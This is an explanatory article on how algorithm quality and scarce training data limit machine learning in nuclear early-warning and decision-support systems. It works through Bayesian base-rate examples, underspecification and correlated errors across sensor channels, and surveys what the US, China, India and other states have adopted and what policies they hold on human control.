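# Algorithm quality and training data as weaknesses of machine learning in nuclear decision support

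## Nuclear decision support and the place of learning systems in it

Nuclear decision support means collecting, interpreting and presenting information, and proposing options, for the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the sensors, command posts, procedures and links through which leaders learn of an attack and direct nuclear forces. Since the Cold War, computers have done much of this work by following rules that engineers wrote. Nuclear-armed states are now considering learning systems, which are programs that get their behaviour from being fitted to examples. The quality of the algorithm and the examples limits how well such a program can perform, and there are almost no examples of nuclear attack. Aircraft dropped the two bombs used on Japan in 1945, and no nuclear missile attack has ever happened,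 so there are no recordings of one to learn from.

### The warning chain

The American early-warning chain is the best documented. It begins with satellites whose infrared sensors detect the heat of rocket engines. Ground radars track the missile once it climbs above their horizon, and radar aircraft such as the E-3 Sentry fill gaps in coverage. All of these send data to command centres, where signal-processing units search it for signs of a launch or a ballistic trajectory. According to Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a reading that passes a preset threshold automatically generates an alert, though in the United States only if at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat.

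The strict form of this practice, called dual phenomenology, requires the two kinds of sensor to work on different physical principles. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud can fool an infrared detector, but it leaves no missile track on a radar. The protection comes from the sensors failing for different reasons, so it weakens if the same software processes both data streams, since its faults can affect both. *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (Saltini, 2023) describes tabletop exercises in which experts from the five oldest nuclear powers encountered this problem. They wanted separate early-warning systems that did not all rely on the same AI data sources.

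The alert travels over secure channels to posts such as the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. The Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system combines the raw feeds and characterises the threat. Software calculates each missile's trajectory, likely point of impact and the time left, and checks the tracks against intelligence databases to help officers judge whether the alarm is genuine. If they take it seriously, a conference links the president with the defence secretary and senior commanders. Decision-assistance software at Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, and at NORAD, the joint US-Canadian warning command, sets out options and their consequences. Saalman (2026) notes in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* that only the president can authorise nuclear use. Further software then composes the authenticated order.

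All of this has to happen during a missile's flight. A missile fired from Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States, and one fired from a submarine close to the coast may take fifteen minutes or less. Satellites take roughly a minute to detect the plume. Warning officers then have two or three minutes to judge whether their sensors are working and the threat is real, and radar may not confirm a long-range missile until ten minutes or more into its flight. Briefing the president and sending and carrying out an order also take time, so public estimates usually put the time left for the decision at under ten minutes. These are round figures from retired officers and outside analysts, not an official timetable. In a submarine attack, some of the steps would have to overlap or be skipped.

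The minutes matter most for launch under attack, which means firing a retaliatory strike after warning of an incoming attack but before the warheads land. A president who waits may lose the missiles in silos, but launching before impact means acting on sensor data alone, with no explosion to confirm the attack. Saltini writes that both superpowers automated part of their early warning during the Cold War to give officials more time to deliberate, and that both soon found the automation tended to produce false alarms. The present case for learning systems is also that faster processing would leave more time to deliberate.

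Other states organize warning and command differently. China is thought to be building a layered network of warning satellites and over-the-horizon radars. According to Saalman, its nuclear orders would probably go from the Central Military Commission, the country's top military body, directly to the launch units. In India, only a Political Council led by the prime minister can decide to use nuclear weapons. Both countries have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, but this pledge does not by itself rule out launching on warning.

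### Five functions

Five functions in this chain recur in the debate over learning systems. Each takes in different material and goes wrong in its own way.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out | An example of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch detection | Infrared and radar signals | A report of a launch, with place and time | Sunlight on cloud taken for a rocket plume |
| Fusion of sensor reports | Detections from several satellites, radars and aircraft | One set of tracks with predicted impact points | One missile counted as two |
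| Indications-and-warning analysis | Imagery, intercepted signals, troop movements, open sources | A judgement on whether an attack is in preparation | An exercise taken for mobilisation |
| Option planning | Target databases, readiness of forces, the current threat | Feasible strikes and defensive moves | A plan built on an old target location |
| Advice on response | All of the above | A case for one course of action | Well-argued advice from a false premise |

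Functions lower in the table have less data to learn from. Developers of detection software have data on real rocket plumes from missile tests and space launches, though none from a nuclear attack. Analysts of indications and warning have records of decades of crises, none of which ended in a nuclear strike. For advice on response, there are no outcomes to show which advice was good. Saltini points out that real escalation is so scarce that developers have to rely on synthetic data, which come from a simulation or a generative model rather than from measurement. A claim that AI is safe or unsafe "in NC3" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which function it refers to.

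### How a learning system raises an alarm

A small invented classifier shows the mechanics. Suppose an infrared satellite reports two numbers for every bright spot it sees: brightness on an arbitrary scale, and speed in kilometres per second. Engineers collect several thousand past events and label each one "launch" or "not a launch". These labelled events are the training data. The algorithm gives each event a score between 0 and 1 by the formula

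score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = a × brightness + b × speed + c.

Training adjusts a, b and c in small steps until the labelled launches score as close to 1 as possible and everything else scores as close to 0 as possible. If training produces a = 1, b = 2 and c = −7, a rocket with brightness 5 and speed 3 gets z = 4 and a score of 0.98. A patch of sunlit cloud with brightness 6 and speed 0.2 gets z = −0.6 and a score of 0.35.

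Engineers test the classifier on events they held back from training. Suppose these are 100 launches and 900 harmless events. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the classifier might catch 97 launches and raise 18 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 0.9 might cut the false alarms to 2 but increase the missed launches from 3 to 12. Someone has to choose the threshold, because the mathematics does not determine it. The choice depends on how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack, and that judgement is very different for a nuclear warning system than for a spam filter.

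The result depends on the algorithm, the training data and the live data (the satellite's readings in operation). The algorithm here can only draw a straight line between launches and everything else, so if the true boundary is curved, more examples will not correct the resulting errors. The training data determine where the line goes. If the engineers never saw sunlit cloud brighter than 6, they have no evidence about what the classifier should do with cloud at 7.5. The formula still outputs 0.71, which triggers an alarm. The live data can also be wrong because a sensor has drifted or an opponent has interfered with it.

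Four terms recur in the literature on these problems. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in which people use the system, as with the brighter cloud. Calibration is how closely a system's confidence scores match how often it is right. In a well-calibrated system, about seven in ten events with a score of 0.7 should turn out to be launches. Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what a system learns. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model gives a wrong output.

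This classifier has only three adjustable numbers, so anyone can see why the bright cloud set it off. Deep learning, the dominant approach today, stacks many layers of artificial neurons and may have billions of adjustable numbers. Saltini stresses that even specialists can rarely trace how such a network reached a given output. She contrasts deep learning with the rule-based systems already in NC3, which do well when inputs are predictable and badly when they are not. Large language models are deep networks that learn to predict the next piece of text. They have another weakness, which is that they can produce false statements that sound completely confident. They could handle planning and advice, where the inputs and outputs are largely words, but they are much less suited to spotting a plume.

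### How the concern arose

People have worried about nuclear automation for as long as it has existed, but a distinct literature on machine learning dates from about 2018. That year Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation published *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, which drew on workshops with nuclear and AI specialists. Some participants doubted that AI would become capable enough to matter, while others expected that it would and feared it for that reason. Another group, whom Geist and Lohn called "subversionists", worried instead that an adversary would deceive or tamper with the systems a nuclear power relied on. In 2019 Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green followed with *A Stable Nuclear Future?*. They discussed at length automation bias, the tendency of people to trust a machine's output too readily, and argued that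 states unsure of their ability to retaliate would be most tempted to automate. In 2020 Vincent Boulanin and colleagues at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) published *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, an early attempt to survey the subject country by country.

Saalman summarises a 2018 Tsinghua University report by Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng, who argued that AI could be stabilising where states distrust each other, because better reconnaissance gives leaders more credible information. They also argued that AI could be destabilising if it helped one side find mobile missile launchers, since this would weaken the credibility of the other side's retaliation even if its deterrent were not destroyed. The defender's remedies, in their account, include strategic deception and attacks on the enemy's detection devices. Both would spoil the opponent's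 live data, so a state could have strong defensive reasons to corrupt a rival's picture of its forces without wanting a war.

By 2023 attention had moved to deep learning and language models. Saltini reports that specialists disagree about their use. Some hold that opaque and unpredictable models should not be used in critical safety applications. Others agree that the risks are substantial but expect real gains from faster data analysis and better prediction. Saltini recommends a moratorium on integrating high-risk models into NC3, with a scoring system to decide which models count as high-risk.

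### What states have adopted

Public accounts of AI in nuclear forces often don't distinguish equipment in service from trials, plans and guesses. Saalman's survey for SIPRI, which covers China, India and the United States, is the fullest recent account, but the strength of its evidence varies. In the executive summary, Saalman writes that China has integrated precision guidance, which she classes under AI, into its DF-26 missile. In the detailed chapter, which is the safer guide, the claim is only that AI pattern recognition "would" enhance the missile's ability to hit moving ships.

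Older kinds of automation are certainly in service. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated in how they detect and track possible launches. Saltini and her co-authors list automated threat assessment, automatic reporting on the readiness of forces, and the software that displays options. Neither account identifies any of these as a learning system. Saltini's 2023 report says that modernised NC3 "could include machine learning algorithms of unknown types", and public sources offer little more detail.

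The known trials have mostly taken place around the nuclear enterprise rather than inside the warning chain. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that up to 15,000 scientists at American national laboratories would use its models for purposes including nuclear weapons security. Anthropic is evaluating its models in the nuclear domain through a classified collaboration with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains American warheads. Saltini and colleagues conclude from such projects and from official statements that advanced AI is very likely being integrated into NC3. The laboratory projects are weak support for that conclusion, because a physicist at Los Alamos may use a language model every day without any such model being used to handle launch alerts.

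Plans are better documented. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that his command would use AI and machine learning to speed up human decisions. In the passage that Saalman quotes, he spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture", which suggests that adoption had mostly not happened yet. The Air Force's nuclear weapons centre also lists parts of NC3 where it sees potential for AI.

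More recent testimony suggests slow movement. In June 2026 Scharre and Depp, in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judged that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, though some work continued on cybersecurity for NC3. The department was focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office functions, and had used AI to support the first two in its recent operations against Iran. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, from the same month, is more alarming. It infers from government documents, contracting records and commanders' remarks that AI is entering "left of launch" work, which means predicting a missile launch and possibly disabling the missile before it leaves the ground.

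These two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Most American NC3 systems serve conventional missions as well as nuclear ones, and an intelligence tool the Pentagon bought for a conventional war can inform a judgement about an adversary's nuclear forces without anyone having decided to put AI into NC3. Of the five functions, a learning system could most easily enter indications-and-warning analysis this way, and its training data would have been chosen for another purpose.

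Claims about AI elsewhere in the American chain rest on inference. Saltini and colleagues expect AI in the next version of a naval data link for fusing sensor reports, although they acknowledge that its manufacturer, BAE Systems, does not mention AI. For option planning, they start from the Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which they read as making "adaptive nuclear planning" an essential function, and they picture software that keeps generating and re-ranking strike options as intelligence comes in. They acknowledge that much of NC3 is secret and that they inferred these uses from the information available.

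In China, the best-documented uses involve imagery. Saalman cites media reports that the Jilin-1 observation satellite gained AI software in 2022 that identified small objects with 95 per cent precision. If "precision" is used in its technical sense, 95 of every 100 objects the software reported were real, but the figure does not show how many it missed. Contracts from 2020 show that military units ordered image analysis and multisource data fusion for satellites. Researchers have worked on using deep learning to combine data from several radars and on predicting the course of hypersonic gliders, and a military laboratory has tested an experimental system on two commercial language models. Any of this could serve nuclear warning, but none of it proves that nuclear warning already relies on it.

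Indian officials say almost nothing about AI in nuclear decision support. A 2022 defence ministry report on military AI does not contain the word "nuclear", and the clearest Indian example in Saalman's survey is the use of AI in manufacturing missiles, which is not decision support. For Russia, Britain and France, the main public source is still Saltini's 2023 table of official and expert views. Russian experts say AI is already used to guard sites and patrol routes and to support day-to-day decisions. British and French officials express interest in data fusion and planning aids, and French officials also express interest in early warning. Most of these statements are about usefulness and do not establish what is in service. Neither survey covers Pakistan, Israel or North Korea.

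Public evidence indicates interest in learning systems for all five functions, and research or procurement for several. It neither confirms nor rules out a learning system in any state's nuclear launch-warning chain, and outsiders cannot quantify how much information is missing. Governments keep secret the types of algorithm they use or intend to use. Assessing the quality of these systems would require that information, along with the training data and test results.

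### Policies on human control

States have been more open about who decides. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. The Trump administration issued no new review in 2025, so it is uncertain whether that promise still stands, but Saalman finds no sign that anyone has revoked it, and Cotton repeated it to the Senate under the new administration. The United States applies a looser standard to conventional weapons, "appropriate levels of human judgment". Systems that serve both nuclear and conventional missions do not fit clearly under either standard.

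In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping jointly affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A year later, in its white paper on arms control, China returned to broader wording about human control of "relevant weapons systems", without singling out nuclear ones. India told a United Nations forum in 2025 that human judgement was essential in the use of autonomous weapons, but it has made no equivalent commitment on nuclear weapons. Saltini found that the five oldest nuclear powers all accept the idea of humans in the loop, but that it was unclear whether they mean the same thing by it.

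The 2022 American wording covers more than the joint statement with China because it applies to informing the president as well as to the decision. It remains unsettled what a human must do to satisfy it. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a conversation with two former American officials who worked on nuclear policy, presents the agreement with China as only a starting point and then discusses where AI could enter early warning. Saltini doubts that control stays genuine once a system has more information than its operators or works too fast for them to intervene. An officer who confirms a fused track on a screen has kept a human in the loop, even if the software that produced the track was trained on bad data.

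## Statistical arguments about events that have almost never happened

A human who confirms a warning depends on what the software learned, and nearly all the available training data comes from peacetime. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023) bases an argument about nuclear risk on this fact. CNA, an American defence research organisation, carried out the study for the State Department.

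### Peacetime data for use in war

Designers would want a nuclear decision-support system to work in competition (the everyday rivalry of peacetime), in crisis and in war. Crises and wars are rare and tend to differ from one another. Most of the available data therefore come from competition, and a system trained on them may be badly prepared for the conditions in which leaders would need it most. McDonnell and colleagues add that the same act can mean different things and call for different responses in peace, crisis and war. The right label for an example thus depends on its context, which is a problem in addition to the shortage of examples.

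They illustrate this with a massive cyberattack. In their example, a decision-support system learns in peacetime that such an attack could warrant a nuclear response. Later, two nuclear powers are fighting a major war that has killed thousands on both sides, and one of them launches a cyberattack instead of firing missiles. Here the cyberattack may be a step towards de-escalation. A system trained only on peacetime data might not recognise this and recommend nuclear use, and a leader who relies on it might escalate because of the system's error.

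A formula like the satellite classifier's shows how this could happen. Let the score for "this act calls for a grave response" depend on the severity of the act, from 0 to 10, and on a variable called war, which is 1 in wartime and 0 otherwise:

z = severity + d × war − 5.

In peacetime data, war is always 0, so d × war is 0 for any d, and training leaves d at its starting value. An attack of severity 8 gets z = 3 and a score of 0.95 in peacetime. In wartime, the same attack scores 0.95 if d is 0 but 0.05 if d is −6. Both versions of the model fit every peacetime example equally well, so a million more peacetime examples would not help anyone choose between them.

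The cyberattack thought experiment doesn't explain how a system would learn that a cyberattack warrants a nuclear response. No government has ever answered a cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so no peacetime record could teach this. The system would have to learn it from doctrine or from the judgement of whoever labelled the data. Designers could also write in a rule for wartime. The system's behaviour in war would then depend on what they expected war to be like, and they would have no nuclear war to check those expectations against.

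A system could also err by missing a real attack. A headquarters may lose contact with several early-warning sensors because of a technical fault or an attack, and McDonnell and colleagues worry that a system might mistake a fault for an attack. But nearly all peacetime outages are faults, so a system trained on them could just as easily dismiss outages caused by an attack at the start of a war.

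Marion Messmer of Chatham House, a British policy institute, writes in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) that a system trained on other kinds of crisis would be more likely to miss or misread signals in a nuclear one, because the history and strategic culture of the states involved shape each event. Vladislav Chernavskikh adds in a background paper for SIPRI (2024) that data are especially scarce for today's world of several nuclear rivals. States also keep their declared nuclear policies deliberately vague, which gives a decision-support system even less information.

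Researchers who study other rare disasters have the same problem. *Beyond the Norm* (2025) surveys synthetic data for rare events such as blackouts and disease outbreaks. It reports that data on events that trigger one another are harder to obtain than data on isolated events, because several separate systems must have recorded them in sync. A nuclear crisis would probably be an event of this kind, with troop movements, cyberattacks and sensor failures each affecting how people interpret the others. None of these works tests a warning system. They give good reasons to expect failure under distribution shift, but no estimate of how often it would happen.

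### How much an alarm would prove

Even a system with excellent training data would face a difficulty that comes from the rarity of attack. The difficulty is the same for learning systems, rule-based software and human officers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the chance that an alarm is true:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) / P(alarm).

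Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 1,000 in any year, and the system detects 99% of attacks. The first number, the base rate, is made up, and nobody knows the true rate. *Nuclear War from a Cosmic Perspective* (2015) describes even the probability of an accidental nuclear war as unknown, with estimates that vary widely.

Over 100,000 years of operation, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would report 99 of them. If it also raised one false alarm a century, it would raise 1,000 false alarms. Of the 1,099 alarms, 9% would be true. For an alarm to have an even chance of being true, false alarms would have to be about as rare as attacks, or roughly one in 1,000 years.

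A warning system has to judge many events that turn out to be harmless, such as space launches and reflections. If there are 1,000 of these a year (another invented figure), one false alarm a century means one error in 100,000 judgements. The table extends the calculation.

| False alarms | Errors per event judged | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| One a decade | 1 in 10,000 | 1% |
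| One a century | 1 in 100,000 | 9% |
| One in 1,000 years | 1 in 1 million | 50% |
| One in 10,000 years | 1 in 10 million | 91% |

These requirements are strict by the usual standards of machine learning. With its threshold at 0.9, the satellite classifier wrongly flagged 2 of 900 harmless events. At 1,000 events a year, it would raise about two false alarms. If officers treated each alarm as a warning of attack, each warning would have roughly a 1 in 2,500 chance of being true. Engineers would also need many tests to show that any system errs as rarely as the lower rows require.

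People tend to overlook the base rate when they hear that a detector is accurate. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on inspecting buildings and bridges, calls this mistake particularly common in evaluations of machine learning for very rare events. *Provocative radio transients and base rate bias* (2012) gives an example from the search for extraterrestrial signals, in which ten signals in a million are artificial and the detector is wrong about 0.1% of the time. The detector would flag about 10 artificial signals and about 1,000 natural ones, so a detection would be right about 1% of the time, not the 99.9% that a careless reader would assume.

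Computer security researchers have faced this problem for longer. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that software for detecting network intruders is useful only if it combines a high detection rate with a very low false alarm rate. Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, wrote in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the warning still held and that people in the field still did not clearly understand how low the false alarm rate must be.

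An alarm with a 9% chance of being true is informative enough to justify checking another sensor, but far too weak to justify a launch. Part of the danger is in how people would describe such an alarm. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a leader who asks an AI system whether an enemy nuclear attack is "likely". The system interprets the word as a probability above 50% and answers yes, and the leader concludes that the probability is much higher than the system calculated.

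The answer also depends heavily on the invented base rate. With one false alarm a century, an alarm would be about 50% likely to be true if the yearly chance of an attack were 1 in 100, but only about 1% likely if it were 1 in 10,000. People who disagree about how likely an attack is can therefore reasonably draw very different conclusions from the same alarm.

The base rate of attack rises in a crisis. If the chance of attack during one month of a crisis is 1 in 100, and a system raises one false alarm a century, it has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of raising one that month, so an alarm would be 92% likely to be true. This is a reasonable argument for taking warnings more seriously in a crisis, but it assumes that the false alarm rate stays at its peacetime level. CNA's argument gives reason to doubt that assumption, because in a crisis forces disperse, opponents jam sensors, and equipment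 runs in ways that it never does in peacetime. If the false alarm rate rose to one a year, an alarm that month would be only about 11% likely to be true. Peacetime performance cannot show which figure is closer to the truth.

### The threshold and the costs of error

Bayes' rule yields a probability, and somebody then has to decide how high it must be to justify an alarm. Let p be the probability of attack given everything the system has received. An alarm is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA, where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm. Silence has an expected cost of p × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed attack. The alarm is the cheaper choice when p × C_miss exceeds (1 − p) × C_FA, which rearranges to

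p > C_FA / (C_FA + C_miss).

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 0.01, well below the alarm's 9% chance of being true. If a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 0.99.

The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm sets off. If an officer only has to check a second sensor, a false alarm wastes a few minutes of attention and the threshold can be very low, but a false alarm that leads a president to launch could start a nuclear war by mistake. The harm from a missed attack depends on what the country could still do after absorbing a strike, so a state with missile submarines at sea loses less by waiting than one with all its missiles in silos. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), which applies Bayesian methods to intelligence warnings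 and revisits Pearl Harbor, treats the decision as one of when to alert a superior. The analyst has to balance the risk of a false alert against the risk of a missed one while leaving the lead time that the response plans assume.

No data set contains C_FA or C_miss, the harms assigned to a false alarm and a miss. They are judgements about the value of lives and of deterrence, which political leaders would normally expect to make. But an engineer who leaves the threshold at the software's default of 0.5 also makes this judgement, by treating a false alarm as exactly as bad as a miss.

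The formula also requires a real probability, and a learning system's score usually isn't one. Because attacks are so rare, engineers would have to add many simulated ones to the training data. Suppose one event in ten in that data is an attack, and the scores are well calibrated on it. A score of 0.9 then means odds of 9 to 1. The odds in the training data started at 1 to 9, so the evidence has multiplied them by 81. In service, with one attack in 1,000 years and 1,000 events a year, the odds start at about one in a million, and the same evidence raises them to only about 1 in 12,000. Statisticians can correct for this difference, but only with the true base rate, which nobody knows.

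### Models that pass the same test and then disagree

The undetermined d in the cyberattack formula is a small example of a general problem that D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Engineers who judge only by that test get an arbitrary one of these models, and the models may behave very differently once conditions change.

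D'Amour and colleagues give an example from epidemics. In the simplest standard model, β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/D, and only that rate can be estimated from early data. Growth is 0.2 a day both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 1.2 and D = 1, so the early case counts would look the same. Yet about 30% of the population is infected at the peak with the first pair, and about 1.5% with the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two fits of this kind that match the early observations identically but predict peaks orders of magnitude apart. The forecast failed even though the model was correct, since they had generated the data from it.

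A forecaster of nuclear crises would be in a worse position than epidemiologists, who can narrow the choice with outside knowledge, for example by studying how long patients stay infectious. Nobody has a comparable independent measurement of how a peacetime rivalry turns into a nuclear war.

The same thing happens in deep learning. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 that differed only in the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the model's starting values and the order of the training examples. On the ordinary test, the copies averaged 75.9% correct, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary test was almost no help in predicting its score on the pixelated images.

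The same problem appeared in ten medical models for detecting diabetic eye disease, which differed only in how the last stage of training began. Their accuracy varied more from model to model on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on each of the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one. This is troubling for a warning system whose officers rely on its confidence scores, because checking calibration on familiar sensors would miss such a difference.

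Underspecification is a separate problem from having the wrong data. Misleading data alone should make identical training runs all go wrong in the same way, but underspecification makes them go wrong in different ways, for reasons no one chose. A military that retrained its warning software after a routine update could change how the software behaves in a crisis without seeing any change in the test scores.

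Engineers can partly address these problems with stress tests designed around the behaviour they need. D'Amour and colleagues suggest that holding models to such behaviour need not reduce ordinary accuracy. Engineers can also train several copies of a model and watch for disagreement. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary test images, but on 51% of images of familiar objects in unfamiliar settings. Disagreement could therefore alert officers that the system is facing unfamiliar conditions, but they would get no such warning when all the copies make the same mistake.

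### Redundancy when channels share training data

Dual phenomenology multiplies two small error rates together, and the multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent.

If an infrared channel and a radar channel each wrongly report an attack once in every 1,000 events, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same event once in a million. If instead 5% of each channel's errors have a common cause that always affects both, those shared errors occur at a rate of 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. Chance coincidences among the remaining errors add slightly less than one in a million. The two channels are then wrong together about 50 times as often, although each is as accurate as before.

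At 1,000 events a year, this moves a joint false alarm from once in 1,000 years to once in 20. If the pair together still detects 99% of attacks, and attacks still come once in 1,000 years, the chance that a joint alarm is true falls from about 50% to about 2%. A third channel with the same flaw would hardly help, because it would make the same shared errors. Cutting each channel's error rate tenfold would make joint errors rarer, but if 5% of the remaining errors were still shared, the joint error rate would be about 500 times the rate expected if the channels' errors were independent.

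The 5% is an assumption, but shared training data are a plausible source of such errors. If engineers train both channels on attacks from one simulator, and that simulator misrepresents what a decoy or a large rocket breaking up looks like, the infrared and radar models will each learn a version of the same mistake. Inspecting only the hardware would not reveal it.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions and found that they often make the same errors. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, shared more errors. More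 accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, so the best systems from two suppliers might still make many of the same errors.

A majority vote among several models is not necessarily more accurate than a single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a majority vote among 15 models on legal questions. The vote was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the majority often outvoted it, because models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

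These percentages cannot be used in the radar calculation. They measure how often models that have erred choose the same wrong answer, whereas the 5% is the share of one channel's errors that the other repeats. Text models answering exam questions also have far more in common than an infrared detector and a radar. The studies do show that different software names are weak evidence of independence. A buyer would have to test both channels on the same difficult events and measure their joint errors directly.

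### Launch data and intent data

The strongest reply to these arguments is that data are scarcer for some tasks than for others. Developers of launch-detection software already use data from space launches and missile tests, and recent wars have added ballistic missile launches under combat conditions. Engineers can usually find out afterwards what each object was and where it went, so the labels are reliable. The physics of rocket motors and ballistic flight also limits what a model can reasonably learn, and the crisis forecaster lacks this kind of outside knowledge.

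Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3* reported on a public debate in early 2025 in which the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued for using AI to speed up pattern recognition, classification and the calculation of flight paths, and so give leaders more time. Her opponent, Paul Scharre, objected that there is no training data set for nuclear war. Both make a good point, but about different tasks. An AI system would need examples of nuclear war to judge that one is starting, but not to calculate a flight path.

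Even for launches, the available data have limits. Tests and space launches mostly involve one rocket at a time, often from a known site and after an announcement. A large nuclear attack could involve hundreds of missiles at once, along with decoys, jamming and damaged sensors. Individual plumes would resemble those in past data, but the fusion software that has to count and match the tracks would have been trained and tested on a scene like this only in simulation.

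A launch signature also doesn't show what the missile carries or why someone fired it, which are the most important facts. Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer, in a 2025 paper for SIPRI, point out that Russia's Iskander system fires short-range missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads. American early-warning satellites detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that the victim of a cyberattack on a space system that supports both nuclear and conventional forces might treat it as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. Even if the sensors worked perfectly in each case, someone would still have to infer the intention behind what they recorded.

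There are no positive examples of an intention to start a nuclear war between nuclear-armed states. Every day so far has been a negative example, so a program that always output "no attack" would have a perfect record. Past conventional surprise attacks are partial substitutes, but Messmer doubts that their warning signs carry over, and no one can test whether they do.

Some commercial claims make it easy to confuse data on missile tests with data on nuclear attacks. The SIPRI background paper mentions Rhombus Power, an American company that claims to have alerted government customers to imminent North Korean missile launches. If the claim is true, software can learn to recognise preparations for a launch. North Korea tests missiles often enough to supply examples, and each forecast soon proves right or wrong. But none of those launches so far has been a nuclear attack. Preparations for an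 attack might look much the same, or the attacker might hide them.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) lists clear evaluation criteria and time for human review among the features of lower-risk applications. Launch detection largely meets the first condition, but there is barely any time for review once missiles are in flight. Judging an adversary's intent over several weeks leaves plenty of time for review, but analysts have no agreed way to score the judgment, because a crisis that ends peacefully does not reveal how close it came to war.

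### Whether general-purpose models escape the problem

General-purpose models may offer a way around the shortage. Their developers first train them on enormous collections of text, images or both, and then adapt them to a particular job. The SIPRI background paper notes that this second stage needs significantly less data than the first. A language model's training data may also include histories of the Cuban missile crisis, military doctrine and decades of argument about deterrence. It could contain many statements that war changes the meaning of a cyberattack, which CNA's peacetime classifier had no way to learn.

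"AI systems are terrible at adapting to novelty," Scharre said in the 2025 debate, and he expected a nuclear crisis to be the kind of situation in which one would fail catastrophically. He was especially worried that a system might predict events accurately in peacetime and then go wrong in a crisis, after people had stopped checking it because of its good record. That worry follows from the statistics, since a long run of correct peacetime answers is compatible with any value of d.

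His general statement about novelty is harder to defend as a permanent limit. McDonnell and colleagues also called contemporary systems "narrow and brittle" in 2023, but added that the problem might become less relevant if researchers made AI more flexible. Models have changed quickly since both remarks. Earlier experiments by D'Amour and colleagues had already given some reason for optimism. Alongside ResNet-50, they tested a larger classifier that had first been trained on about 300 million images. It classified 55.5% of the pixelated pictures correctly, compared with 19.7% for ResNet-50. Broader training helped a great deal, but the larger model still scored far below the 86.2% it achieved on the ordinary test, and copies of it still varied much more on some kinds of damaged image than on clean ones.

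The Colombian law benchmark, from October 2026, is more recent evidence that broad training can cover specialised subjects. A score of 90.5% is impressive for a general-purpose model, but Colombian law is written down and the benchmark's questions have correct answers. The models also tended to fail on the same questions, and Kim and colleagues similarly found that more accurate models share more errors. If general-purpose models did fail in a future crisis, several of them might give the same wrong assessment, and their agreement would look like confirmation.

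Better performance on unfamiliar problems would weaken Scharre's objection, but the data on outcomes would still be missing. Someone can check a model's answer to an unfamiliar puzzle against the solution. The literature on nuclear crises, however, contains many interpretations of a few events, such as the crisis of October 1962. A model could learn from this literature how experts argue about escalation, but not how often they would be right, so there would be nothing against which to calibrate its stated confidence about the next crisis.

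Adding classified data would only partly help. The SIPRI paper mentions proposals to extend general-purpose models with classified nuclear material, but warns that restricted access, even within national security circles, could make the results harder to examine. Classified files may record near-misses and force movements unknown to the public, which would improve the data on crises, but they contain no additional nuclear wars between nuclear-armed states.

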